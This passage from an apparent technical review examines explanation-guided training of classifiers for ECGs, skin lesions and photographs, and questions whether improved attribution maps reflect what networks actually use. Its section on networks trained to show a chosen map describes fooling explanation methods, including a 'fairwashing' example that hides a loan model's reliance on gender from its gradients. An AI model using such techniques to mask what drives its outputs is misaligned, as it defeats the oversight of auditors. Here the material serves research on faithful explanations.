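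The proposed remedy adds Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty to the loss on altered inputs. Measurements on a set of digit images suggest why the two might complement each other. With the penalty alone, the typical gradient in the irrelevant region was tiny (0.0023), but it was still 26% of the gradient in the relevant region, so the penalty had evidently weakened the network's response to both regions. With interval bounds alone, the gradient in the irrelevant region was only 5% of that in the relevant region, but its typical size was 6.7. The combined method made both the gradient in the irrelevant region and its ratio to the gradient in the relevant region small.

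### Results on digits and plants

Each digit image had the digit in one half and a simple coloured decoy in the other, with the sides chosen at random. The decoy indicated the correct digit in the training images but a wrong one in the test images. This test is harder than the one by Ross and colleagues, which used a small grey square as the decoy, and every method had done equally well on that.

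The plant images show healthy and diseased leaves, and ordinary networks relied partly on the nutrient solution behind the leaf. The third collection contains the images of skin lesions with coloured patches that Rieger and colleagues had used. The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs. The "worst" columns give accuracy for the worst class of digits or plants, or the worst of three groups of skin images.

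| Training | Digits, average (%) | Digits, worst (%) | Plants, average (%) | Plants, worst (%) | Skin, average (%) | Skin, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 71.3 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5 | 10.0 | 67.9 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 | 77.1 | 55.2 |
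| Worst-case search | 67.6 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |

The results on the digits fit the theory well. Random noise did poorly, as the weight calculation predicts when half of each image is irrelevant. No single method exceeded 73% accuracy, but both combinations reached 97%. Both parts of the combination were necessary. The accuracy of worst-case search with the penalty fell to 75.5% when Heo and colleagues cut the guidance weight from 1 to 0.0001, and to 59.5% when they instead cut the permitted alteration from 3 to 0.0001.

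They also trained a small transformer on the digits with the attention guidance that Miao and colleagues had used for chest X-rays. It scored 19.0%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary training and 64.6% for worst-case search. Adding attention guidance to worst-case search did not improve average accuracy. These results are a reason for caution about methods like IECG, although IECG guides a much larger network and has no planted decoy to overcome.

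The plant results are less informative because Heo and colleagues made the test images by replacing the background with its average colour, which favoured any network trained to ignore background changes. The test measures the insensitivity they trained for, not performance on leaves photographed outside the laboratory. Combining methods did not always help, since worst-case search alone did slightly better than worst-case search with the penalty.

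A fourth test used six classes of everyday photographs and a larger, pretrained network. Ordinary training reached 96.4% accuracy. Adding the gradient penalty alone lowered this to 88.3%, while combining the penalty with worst-case search gave 94.6%. When noise was added to the irrelevant regions, the ordinary network fell to 87.5% and the combined method only to 93.8%. The combined method was therefore 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on normal images, but 6.3 points more accurate on noisy ones.

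Worst-case search with the penalty was also the slowest method. On the skin images, it took 7.0 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.5 times for interval bounds with the penalty and 2.3 times for the penalty alone.

### Fewer false alarms but more missed cancers

The worst-group score for skin lesions rose by 11.6 points, but the results for each group are less encouraging. The last column averages the two groups whose images have no patch to help the model.

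| Training | Benign with patch (%) | Benign without patch (%) | Cancer (%) | Average without patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5 | 55.9 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Worst-case search | 99.0 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Interval bounds | 98.5 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 98.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 99.6 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

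Every guided network recognised more of the benign lesions without patches but missed more cancers. With the best method, the share of cancers found fell by 9 points. An ordinary network that has learned to associate patches with benign lesions will tend to classify a lesion without a patch as cancer. This catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, and removing the shortcut reverses both effects. Heo and colleagues treat the smaller gap between the groups as a sign that the network relies less on the patch, which is reasonable. However, the network became only about 2 points better at telling cancer from benign lesions, which is within the variation between runs. A clinic most concerned about missing cancers might prefer the original network, or might lower the guided network's threshold for reporting cancer.

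Heo and colleagues also tested reliance on the patch by painting over it with its average colour. The accuracy of the network trained with worst-case search fell from 99.0% to 62.2% on those benign images, so it still depended heavily on the patch. With interval bounds, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.6%, and with interval bounds and the penalty, from 99.6% to 82.5%. These figures varied by 10 to 17 points between runs, but even the best method apparently left the network sensitive to the patch. One likely reason is that erasing a bright patch changes the image far more than the alterations the search found in training.

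### Controlling the gradient throughout the region

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, offer another explanation. Wicker and Piratla had worked on the earlier study, and the new one argues that its combined method still checks the gradient only at the training example. They instead penalise the largest gradient that a program can find anywhere in the permitted region:

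guidance loss = max over ξ of ‖m · ∂f(x + m · ξ)/∂x‖

Here m marks the irrelevant values, and ξ is an alteration of limited size. In the earlier example, the score 3x² − 2x³ has a slope of 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but 1.5 at x = 0.5. The original penalty misses this slope, but the new one detects it if the region extends to x = 0.5.

They estimate the maximum by random sampling, search or interval bounds, much as Heo and colleagues did for the loss. On skin lesions, random sampling raised worst-group accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 70.9% for interval bounds with the ordinary penalty. On plants, interval bounds on the gradient did best, at 82.3% compared with 76.0%, while random sampling scored only 66.5% and varied by 29 points between runs. The idea seems sound, but no single version was best on both datasets. The approach also puts a map back into the loss, so one method can both correct maps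 and train insensitivity.

Neither approach protects against a shortcut outside the mask. In tests with two shortcuts, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found that training against the background alone lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on the group of images affected by the other shortcut. Kraus and colleagues had seen the same kind of switch from one shortcut to the other when they penalised only one of the two in sleep recordings.

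Heo and colleagues tested only images. Applying these methods to ECGs would raise a further difficulty, because an alteration must never create or remove a sign of disease. Random values added to the flat line between heartbeats can resemble the fibrillatory waves of atrial fibrillation, and a network trained to ignore them might ignore the real waves too. Altering a stretch already ruined by a loose electrode would be much safer.

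### Pretraining on P waves or heartbeat timing

Developers can also influence what an ECG network uses by choosing what it learns first. Zannini, Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations*, used two convolutional networks that detect atrial fibrillation from ten seconds of lead II. One can combine information from the whole recording, so it is suited to analyzing rhythm. The other is suited to analyzing the shape of single waves, because each of its units receives input from at most 0.6 seconds of the recording.

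The long-range network first learned to predict the standard deviation of the RR intervals, and the short-range network learned to find P waves. These pretraining tasks cover the two main signs of atrial fibrillation. Each network was then trained to detect atrial fibrillation with zero to eight of its nine convolutional layers frozen. A frozen layer keeps what it learned in pretraining, so the more layers were frozen, the less the network could learn to use anything else.

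Zannini and colleagues mapped relevance with deep Taylor decomposition, a method closely related to layer-wise relevance propagation. Their focus score for the long-range network was the average relevance at the R peaks divided by the average outside the QRS complex. It rose from 7.43 in the original network to 40.39 with eight frozen layers. For the short-range network, they divided the relevance of P waves and fibrillatory waves by that of everything else. This ratio rose from 0.91 with three frozen layers to 3.05 with eight.

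The better focus came with a loss of accuracy when many layers were frozen. The original long-range network was 95.00% accurate. Freezing three layers gave 95.23%, a difference of about two recordings out of 986, but freezing eight gave only 87.02%. The short-range network also lost accuracy when most of its layers were frozen. Zannini and colleagues suggest freezing four or five layers as a compromise.

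Swapping the pretraining tasks served as a control. When the short-range network first learned to predict RR variability, its relevance became less concentrated on the R peaks than in the original network. Pretraining therefore sharpens the maps only if the network is built to learn the pretraining task.

The study also has evidence, separate from the maps, that the long-range network relied on rhythm. With eight frozen layers, the network wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in 18.2% of recordings without it. RR intervals in these misclassified recordings varied by 51% of their average length, compared with 23% in the ones it classified correctly. The network seems to have treated almost any irregular rhythm as atrial fibrillation. Irregular rhythm is clinically relevant, but the network relied on it too much, since other conditions also make the heartbeat irregular.

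Used together, the best pair of specialised networks was 96.04% accurate, compared with 95.33% for the original pair. That is about seven more recordings classified correctly, and the gain may be partly luck because Zannini and colleagues picked the pair after comparing every combination. They warn that relevance maps are not direct evidence of what a network uses.

### Choosing training examples by their maps

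*Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification* (Dangeti, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses explanation maps to decide which recordings a network should keep learning from. Its method, ERTS, builds on progressive data dropout, which saves computation by skipping examples the network already classifies confidently. Some of the remaining examples are difficult but useful, while others are noisy or wrongly labelled. ERTS computes a Grad-CAM map for each remaining example and skips those whose maps look diffuse. In the last round, the network trains on all the data again. The method needs no clinical mask, but this means that a recording whose map concentrates on an artefact can pass the filter.

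The focus score rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and averages the highest tenth of its values, which may not measure focus at all. A map of 20 positions with one at 1, one at 0.2 and the rest at 0 scores 0.6. A map with 19 positions at 1 and one at 0 scores 1, although it highlights nearly the whole recording.

The filter's threshold is also unclear. According to the published formula, a higher threshold should remove more recordings, but in the experiments it removed fewer. The threshold value may be the share of recordings to keep.

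Dangeti and colleagues tested three networks on each of three ECG collections, and ERTS had the highest F1 in all nine combinations. On PTB-XL, they report gains of 0.008 to 0.010 over the best version of data dropout without maps. However, their detailed results include a stronger version, which skips the same number of examples but picks them at random. Against this version, the gains were 0.003 or 0.004 on PTB-XL, 0.002 to 0.004 on the second collection, and 0.005 to 0.008 on the third. Without repeated training runs, it's hard to tell gains this small from chance, although a gain in all nine combinations is encouraging.

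The reduction in training is clearer. On PTB-XL, one network with ERTS used the equivalent of 18.9 full passes through the training data, compared with 27.4 for the random version and 100 for ordinary training. This count excludes the computation needed to produce the maps. Stronger filtering lowered the same network's F1 from 0.659 to 0.592.

In one analysis, 54% of the recordings the filter removed were normal ECGs. Dangeti and colleagues suggest that normal recordings have diffuse maps because they contain no abnormality to highlight. If so, a diffuse map can be the correct explanation of a normal ECG, and the filter would remove good examples along with noisy ones. The same could happen with the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation.

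## Does a corrected map show what the model uses?

Guidance usually improves a network's maps far more than its accuracy. Even without a gain in accuracy, a better map may indicate that the network bases its diagnoses on more relevant parts of the signal. The map is evidence of this only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network's output depends on.

### Why a better focus score proves little

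A guidance loss can fall because the network stops using a region marked irrelevant, or because it keeps using the region in a way that the map no longer shows. Nothing in the formula favours the first outcome. If researchers then score the same kind of map against the same kind of mask, they are measuring what training has already optimised, so they should expect a higher focus score whether or not the network still uses the region. The correlation between map and mask, which rose for EXGnet, was a score of this kind.

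An input-gradient map can show almost no reliance on an input that the prediction depends on entirely. Suppose a network has one input, x, which the mask marks as irrelevant, and its output is sigmoid(10x), where the sigmoid function turns any score into a probability. At x = 1 the output is 0.99995 and the gradient is 10 × 0.99995 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005, so the map would be close to zero. But setting x to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, which favours neither class.

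A gradient map can show less reliance on an input x when the network relies on it more. At x = 1, the gradient of sigmoid(20x) is about 0.00000004, which is 11,000 times smaller than the gradient of sigmoid(10x). Penalizing this gradient could therefore push the network to depend more on the input it was supposed to ignore.

Other maps would detect the reliance in this case. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that software usually computes maps from the raw score, before the final function turns it into a probability. The raw score here is 10x, so its gradient is 10. Ross and colleagues' penalty on log probabilities would also detect the reliance, as would integrated gradients with a baseline of 0. But a raw score can also be flat at every training example and steep in between, which is why the smoothness theorem matters.

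### Networks trained to show a chosen map

The clearest evidence that a loss can change a map without changing what the network uses comes from researchers who did this deliberately. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) further trained three networks that already recognised everyday objects. They added the squared difference between the attribution map and a chosen mask to the classification loss. This is an ordinary guidance loss, except that the mask marked the frame of the picture as relevant, wherever the object was.

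The table shows the results with Grad-CAM in the loss. A map counted as matching the target if its average squared difference from the mask was at most 0.2.

| Network | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Grad-CAM maps matching the target (%) | Relevance propagation maps matching the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4 | 71.5 | 89.2 | 5.8 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
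| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 81.8 | 0.4 |

In another version, the loss penalised attribution wherever the original map had been strongest, much as a guidance loss penalises regions marked irrelevant. The new DenseNet121 maps avoided those regions. To check whether the network still used them, Heo, Joo and Moon altered pixels in the order of importance given by each map and measured how quickly the predictions got worse. Following the original network's map harmed both networks almost equally, while following the new map did less harm than altering pixels in random order. The network therefore still relied on much the same regions, even though its map no longer showed them.

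This experiment proves that such a loss doesn't guarantee a change in what a network uses, but not that guided medical networks usually keep using the same features. Its masks contradicted the labels. A network can't recognise a streetcar from the edge of a photograph, so the classification loss kept it using the streetcar, and only the map could change. With a correct mask, a network can satisfy both losses by using the relevant region. But in the ISNet experiments, even with accurate lung masks, Grad-CAM guidance produced a network that still used the background without its maps showing it.

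Anders and colleagues explained why explanation maps are so easy to manipulate. Real data occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Training fixes how the output varies among real examples but does little to constrain how it varies in directions in which real data do not vary, and gradients measure those directions too.

Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The input gradient shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and gender's share of the map falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

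A 12-lead ECG has the same kind of redundancy. Apart from rounding, lead III equals lead II minus lead I, and the other three limb leads can be calculated from leads I and II. A network could add 1,000 × (I + III − II) to its score without changing any diagnosis, but its input gradients would become far larger for leads I, II and III than for the other leads.

The general theorem applies when the data vary in only d independent ways within a space of D input values. Another classifier can then give the same outputs as the original on all the data and have almost any gradient map one chooses. The mean squared error between its map and the chosen one is at most d/D, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. If recordings of 5,000 values varied in 100 independent ways, the error would be at most 0.02.

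Anders and colleagues trained image networks to display the number 42 in their explanation maps. The maps scored about 0.8 against the target on a standard index of image similarity, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One altered network showed the number in three kinds of map (input gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients), so comparing them would not have revealed the manipulation. Removing the part of each gradient that points away from real data made the maps much harder to manipulate. Estimating that part took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small photographs.

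Later researchers also manipulated maps by altering the input instead of the network. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) does this for models that combine images and text, using changes too small to see.

### When ordinary guidance changes the map more than the behaviour

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested what happens when the masks are correct and nobody is trying to mislead. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They also added a shortcut, which was a coloured square in one corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in one of the test sets.

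Two of the guidance losses acted on the input gradients: one penalised attribution outside the garment, and the other rewarded a map that matched the garment's outline. These losses raised the share of the map on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the randomised test by at most 1.6 points. With a third loss, which used no map, the network also trained on copies of the images in which an average colour replaced everything except the garment. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less.

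The improvement in the maps was also partly specific to the formula used to compute them in training. It carried over to integrated gradients and to SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over many noisy copies of the input. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and measure how the output changes.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance without maps, by showing the networks only the garment or only the shortcut. If a network was 70% accurate on the garment alone and 90% accurate on the shortcut alone, its preference for the garment would be −20 points. Training on garment-only copies shifted this preference most reliably when the shortcut was a square or a background. The losses on maps had smaller and less consistent effects. No method worked well on the tint, which covers the garment as well as the background.

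When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all their losses on images with the corner square, accuracy on the randomised test rose, the network relied more on the garment, and the maps shifted towards it. But the maps became less faithful, as measured by altering pixels in order of importance. They explain that the maps had shifted further than the network's behaviour had. The unguided network's map was faithful because it highlighted the square, which the network did rely on, even though that was the wrong feature to use.

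The study may underestimate how well losses on maps work. The guidance weight never exceeded 1, and the penalty on outside attribution was sometimes a hundredth of the size of the classification loss, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend balancing the two. But even small weights changed the maps, and larger ones added little. The researchers also chose each weight by its accuracy on the randomised test set, which inflates the results for every method. Ying and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using questions about photographs. Predictions were more accurate when maps were faithful and also agreed with human marks, but agreement without faithfulness did not help.

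### Which map to supervise on an ECG

If guidance can correct a map without changing what the network uses, the choice of map matters. The largest comparison for ECGs, *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), comes from Utrecht and compared 12 attribution methods on 873,710 median beats from 192,257 patients. A median beat is a representative heartbeat that software computes by aligning all the beats in a ten-second recording. The team trained 90 convolutional networks, ten for each of nine diagnostic classes, from different random starting weights. The mean AUROC was above 0.95 in every class.

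The explanation methods produced maps that matched poorly for the same network and the same beat. Maps from closely related methods could match well, with a correlation of 0.96 between two variants of integrated gradients, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. A researcher who trains a network to correct one method's map therefore has little reason to expect the other methods' maps to change in the same way.

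Maps from the same method also differed between retrained networks. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most consistent, at 0.82, while Grad-CAM varied the most. Equally accurate networks may use different parts of the beat, so these differences don't prove that the maps are wrong. But researchers who compare one guided network with one unguided network can mistake ordinary variation for an effect of guidance.

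To test faithfulness, Arends and colleagues replaced the 30% of values that each map ranked highest with noisy interpolations from neighbouring values. AUROC fell to about 0.50 (chance level) with SmoothGrad's ranking, about 0.65 with plain input gradients, and about 0.75 with most other maps. With Grad-CAM, it was still 0.92.

Grad-CAM therefore looks like a poor choice for ECG guidance, although EXGnet uses a variant of it and most of the image studies use it. If a network still works without the values that its map ranks highest, training the map to match a clinical mask may not change much of what the network relies on. Grad-CAM's coarse resolution is probably part of the problem.

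SmoothGrad did best on both tests, but its maps only partly reflect what the network learned. When the researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, most methods' maps lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from SmoothGrad, input gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) kept some. Part of these maps must therefore come from the recording or the network's design. Training with a mask over prominent waves could reward that part too.

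SmoothGrad maps may at least be harder to fake. Heo, Joo and Moon could not make them show a chosen region convincingly without lowering the network's top-five accuracy (how often the correct answer is among its five highest-ranked) by about 10 points. Training with SmoothGrad maps would take a lot of computation, though, because each map needs many gradients.

The Utrecht results don't settle the choice of map for every ECG task. The study used median beats, which have no RR intervals, so it can't show how well maps work for irregular rhythms. It also tested only one convolutional design and did not include attention rollout, the map that IECG guides.

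### Insertion and deletion tests

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two widely used tests of faithfulness and argued that overlap with human marks can't reveal what caused a decision. If a network recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct map should highlight the road, but that map would score poorly against a box drawn around the car.

The deletion test removes parts of the input, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's output at each step. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve indicates a better map. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so the output should rise quickly and a larger area indicates a better map.

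Insertion tests whether the highlighted parts are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion tests whether they are necessary. An ECG repeats its evidence in every beat, so the two tests can give different results. Suppose a network gives first-degree block a probability of 0.9 if the input contains at least one long PR interval and 0.1 otherwise. The recording has ten beats, and the map correctly highlights all ten long PR intervals. Restoring them one at a time gives 0.9 at every step, so the average is 0.9, an excellent insertion score. Removing them one at a time gives 0.9 for nine steps and 0.1 only at the tenth, so the average is 0.82, a very poor score for deletion, where lower is better.

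Suppose another network needs all ten intervals. With the same map, its insertion score is 0.18 and its deletion score is 0.1. The deletion score now looks very good and the insertion score looks very poor, although only the network has changed. Comparing these scores between different networks can therefore be misleading.

### IECG's best and worst scores

Nguyen and colleagues applied both tests to IECG and eight other ECG models. The table gives five of the ten results, with the difference between the two scores in the last column. METS and TolerantECG are pretrained without attention guidance, and Nguyen and colleagues retrained them with the same network design and data as IECG.

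| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IECG, guided through rollout | 45.86 | 33.15 | 12.71 |
| IECG, guided in the last layer | 43.27 | 26.18 | 17.09 |
| METS | 38.42 | 21.24 | 17.18 |
| TolerantECG | 35.89 | 22.75 | 13.14 |
| ECG-FM | 25.23 | 12.09 | 13.14 |

The rollout version had the best insertion score of all ten, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude from this that the highlighted regions are crucial to the predictions. But the insertion test can show only that those regions are sufficient. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes the same point about images, and adds that the result holds only for the sequence of altered inputs used in the test. The deletion test measures whether the regions are crucial, and there the rollout version scored worst of the ten.

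Repeated evidence could explain both results. IECG's guidance loss favours attention to every marked wave in every lead, so the network may learn to make a diagnosis from whichever copies remain. In that case, the poor deletion score would indicate robustness. Alternatively, the network may also use parts of the signal that its map doesn't highlight, and rely on them when the highlighted parts are removed. Circular focus scores can't detect this failure.

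The scores also reflect how well each network handles damaged recordings. Across the ten results, insertion and deletion scores correlate at about 0.65. If both mainly measured faithfulness, the correlation should be negative, because networks with high insertion scores should have low deletion scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes some of this effect, and the rollout version then ranks only sixth.

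Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the missing signal. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for more than 15 attribution methods on one image network and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They proved that this happens even in a linear model. For example, suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ appears more important. If we instead add the same noise to either input, x₁ appears more important because the output changes three times as much.

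Picard and colleagues also found that 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it, so the two tests evaluate a network under different conditions. A network trained to attend to a few marked waves might perform unusually well on a nearly blank recording without depending on those waves in an ordinary one. Flattening a P wave in an ECG would also add evidence of atrial fibrillation.

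A deliberately wrong map can also score well on such tests. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes one, called Fake-CAM, that outperforms leading methods on existing measures of faithfulness. But insertion and deletion do not always conflict on ECGs. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports an insertion score of 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a random map, and a deletion score of 0.21. Removing the top 20% of features lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for the random map.

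IECG's comparison also leaves out IECG trained without guidance, so it can't show whether guidance made the maps more or less faithful. The scale of the scores is unclear too. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as AUROC, but all 20 are below 50, which would mean the model did worse than guessing even when its input was almost complete.

A more specific experiment could distinguish reliance on evidence that recurs in every beat from reliance on something the map does not show. In recordings with first-degree block, a program could move every P wave closer to its QRS complex until all the PR intervals were normal. If the network still reported the block, it would be using something other than the PR interval. Arends and colleagues recommend explaining predictions this way, by changing a recognisable feature and observing the effect on the prediction.

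### Stronger checks

Several checks avoid scoring a map against its own training target, though each has a weakness.

| Check | What success supports | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score a different attribution method | The improvement is not confined to one formula | Related maps can change together without a change in behaviour |
| Hide or alter regions (occlusion) | The output depends on those regions | The altered input may be unrealistic or resemble disease |
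| Compare the map with expert marks not used in training | The map has learned more than the quirks of the training masks | Agreement with experts is not evidence of use |
| Test on data with the shortcut reversed or randomised | The network no longer depends on that shortcut | Other shortcuts may remain |

For the first check, the second explanation method should work on a different principle from the one used in the loss. If the loss uses input gradients, occlusion is a better choice than SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, which also rely on gradients.

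IECG's better match with cardiologists' marks passes the third check and is stronger evidence than EXGnet's focus scores. But neither study tested its network on data with a reversed shortcut.

A reversed data set can be hard to assemble, but researchers can often add a suspected shortcut to existing recordings. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) uses this approach to define a "spurious score". The score is the probability that adding the shortcut makes the network switch to the class associated with that shortcut, measured on inputs that lack the shortcut and that the network assigns to other classes.

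If researchers suspected a network had learned to associate electrical hum with atrial fibrillation, they could add a faint hum to 200 clean recordings that the network had classified as normal. If it then classified 60 of them as atrial fibrillation, the score would be 0.3. Comparing the score before and after guidance would show whether the network now relied less on the hum, whatever its maps looked like.

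## How many annotations, how accurate and how complete?

If a guided network does rely on the regions its map highlights, it will also learn any mistakes in the mask that guided it. Good masks are expensive, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) warns that people's markings, especially those of non-experts, contain errors. Kraus and colleagues' networks needed masks on only 5% of signals and tolerated errors in 10% of the feedback, but the shortcuts were planted and the errors were random. Rao, Böhle and colleagues ran a more systematic test on everyday photographs in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023).

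### Staying inside the box or filling it

Rao and colleagues guided networks that name the objects in photographs from two public collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. The mask for each kind of object was the area inside its boxes. Their energy loss is the share of positive attribution inside the mask, with the sign reversed:

energy loss = −Σᵢ Mᵢ Aᵢ⁺ / Σᵢ Aᵢ⁺

Mᵢ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside, and Aᵢ⁺ is the attribution with negative values set to zero. Faruqui and Dubey's penalty for X-rays uses nearly the same share, computed from only the strongest evidence.

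They compared it with three older losses, each computed after dividing the map by its largest value. The L1 loss averages the absolute difference between map and mask. The cross-entropy loss averages −log of the attribution inside the box and ignores everything outside. The squared penalty, adapted from Ross and colleagues, sums the squared attributions outside the box and ignores those inside. The table shows all four losses for invented maps of six positions, where the box covers the first three.

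| Map | Energy | L1 | Cross-entropy | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.75 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first map could be right if the object fills only a corner of its box. Yet its L1 loss is higher than that of the third map, which extends into the background. The cross-entropy loss doesn't penalize the third map for this.

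In the experiments, the energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and the share of attribution inside the boxes, while the L1 loss usually gave the best overlap between map and box. Each loss did best on the measure closest to its own formula, which is weak evidence for either. A better test used exact object outlines, which were available for some VOC photographs but not used in training. In that test, the energy loss put more of the attribution within the boxes on the object itself.

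Networks that focused better on the boxed objects usually lost some accuracy. In one of the exceptions, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by 7.2 percentage points and F1 by 1.4. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs resembled the training ones, so background clues still worked. For example, a network that had recognised bicycles partly by their riders lost a useful clue when it was trained to focus on the bicycles alone.

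### Few boxes and loose boxes

Rao and colleagues then used boxes for only 1% of the VOC training data, or 25 photographs. The energy loss still raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23.0 points, while F1 fell by 0.3. With boxes on 10% of the photographs, the results were close to those with boxes on all of them. VOC has 20 kinds of object, so most can have had only a few annotated examples, and the networks apparently learned something about backgrounds that applies across kinds of object.

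To keep the guidance loss influential with so few boxes, they multiplied the energy loss's guidance weights by 100, from 0.0005–0.005 to 0.05–0.5. Each box, including any that is wrong, then has much more influence on training, so a hospital with 25 annotated ECGs would need to check them carefully.

In another test, they enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% and scored the maps against the original boxes. The energy loss gave almost the same results at every size, but the L1 loss did markedly worse as the boxes grew. If the 50% applies to each side, the enlarged box has 2.25 times the original area, so over half of it lies outside the original box. The energy loss allows evidence in this border but doesn't require it.

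Rao and colleagues conclude that the energy loss is highly robust to annotation errors, but they tested only boxes that were too large, which still contain the whole object. If a radiologist boxes only one of two lung nodules and the network's evidence is split equally between them, the energy loss is −0.5. Training can lower it to −1 by making the network ignore the second nodule.

### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

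The distribution-shift test used Waterbirds-100, a set of artificially composed photographs. In the training photographs, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, whereas in the test photographs each kind was equally likely to appear on either background. Rao and colleagues annotated 1% of the training photographs. They chose settings using validation data in which the backgrounds also always matched the birds, so the test conditions did not inform their choice.

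*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* compares a standard network with a B-cos network, which is designed so that each pixel's contribution to the output is directly available as a map. The table combines the paper's main results with others from its appendix.

| Network and guidance | Landbirds on water, accuracy (%) | Waterbirds on land, accuracy (%) | All test photographs, accuracy (%) |
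|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, none | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, energy loss on the input map | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| B-cos, L1 loss on the input map | 37.0 | 51.1 | 69.5 |
| Standard, none | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Standard, energy loss on the input map | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Standard, energy loss on the last layer's map | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

Rao and colleagues emphasise the rise in accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1% for waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group. For the B-cos network, however, landbirds on water were the worse group before and after guidance, and their accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. The standard network improved much more when guided in its last layer. Even then, it classified only 56% of landbirds on water correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so it still relied heavily on the background.

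When the task was to name the background instead, the mask marked everything outside the same boxes as relevant. The energy loss raised the B-cos network's accuracy from 80.1% to 83.6%, but lowered the standard network's from 78.1% to 75.1% when applied to the input map. Accurate masks therefore don't guarantee an improvement. The standard network's input maps were noisy, which may have made them hard to guide.

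### Masks that a second network learns

Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action* (2026), avoid human annotation by training a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. Their method, ALIGN, first trains the classifier without masks for 200 iterations, then updates the two networks in turn. For each image, the masker produces a soft mask with values between 0 and 1 and minimises

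mask loss = (p_kept − p_removed − 1)² + 10 × mask size + roughness

Here p_kept is the classifier's probability for the correct label when given only the part of the image inside the mask, and p_removed is its probability when given only the rest. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the first term is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The other terms favour small, smooth masks. The guidance loss, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2, compares the classifier's Grad-CAM map with the mask.

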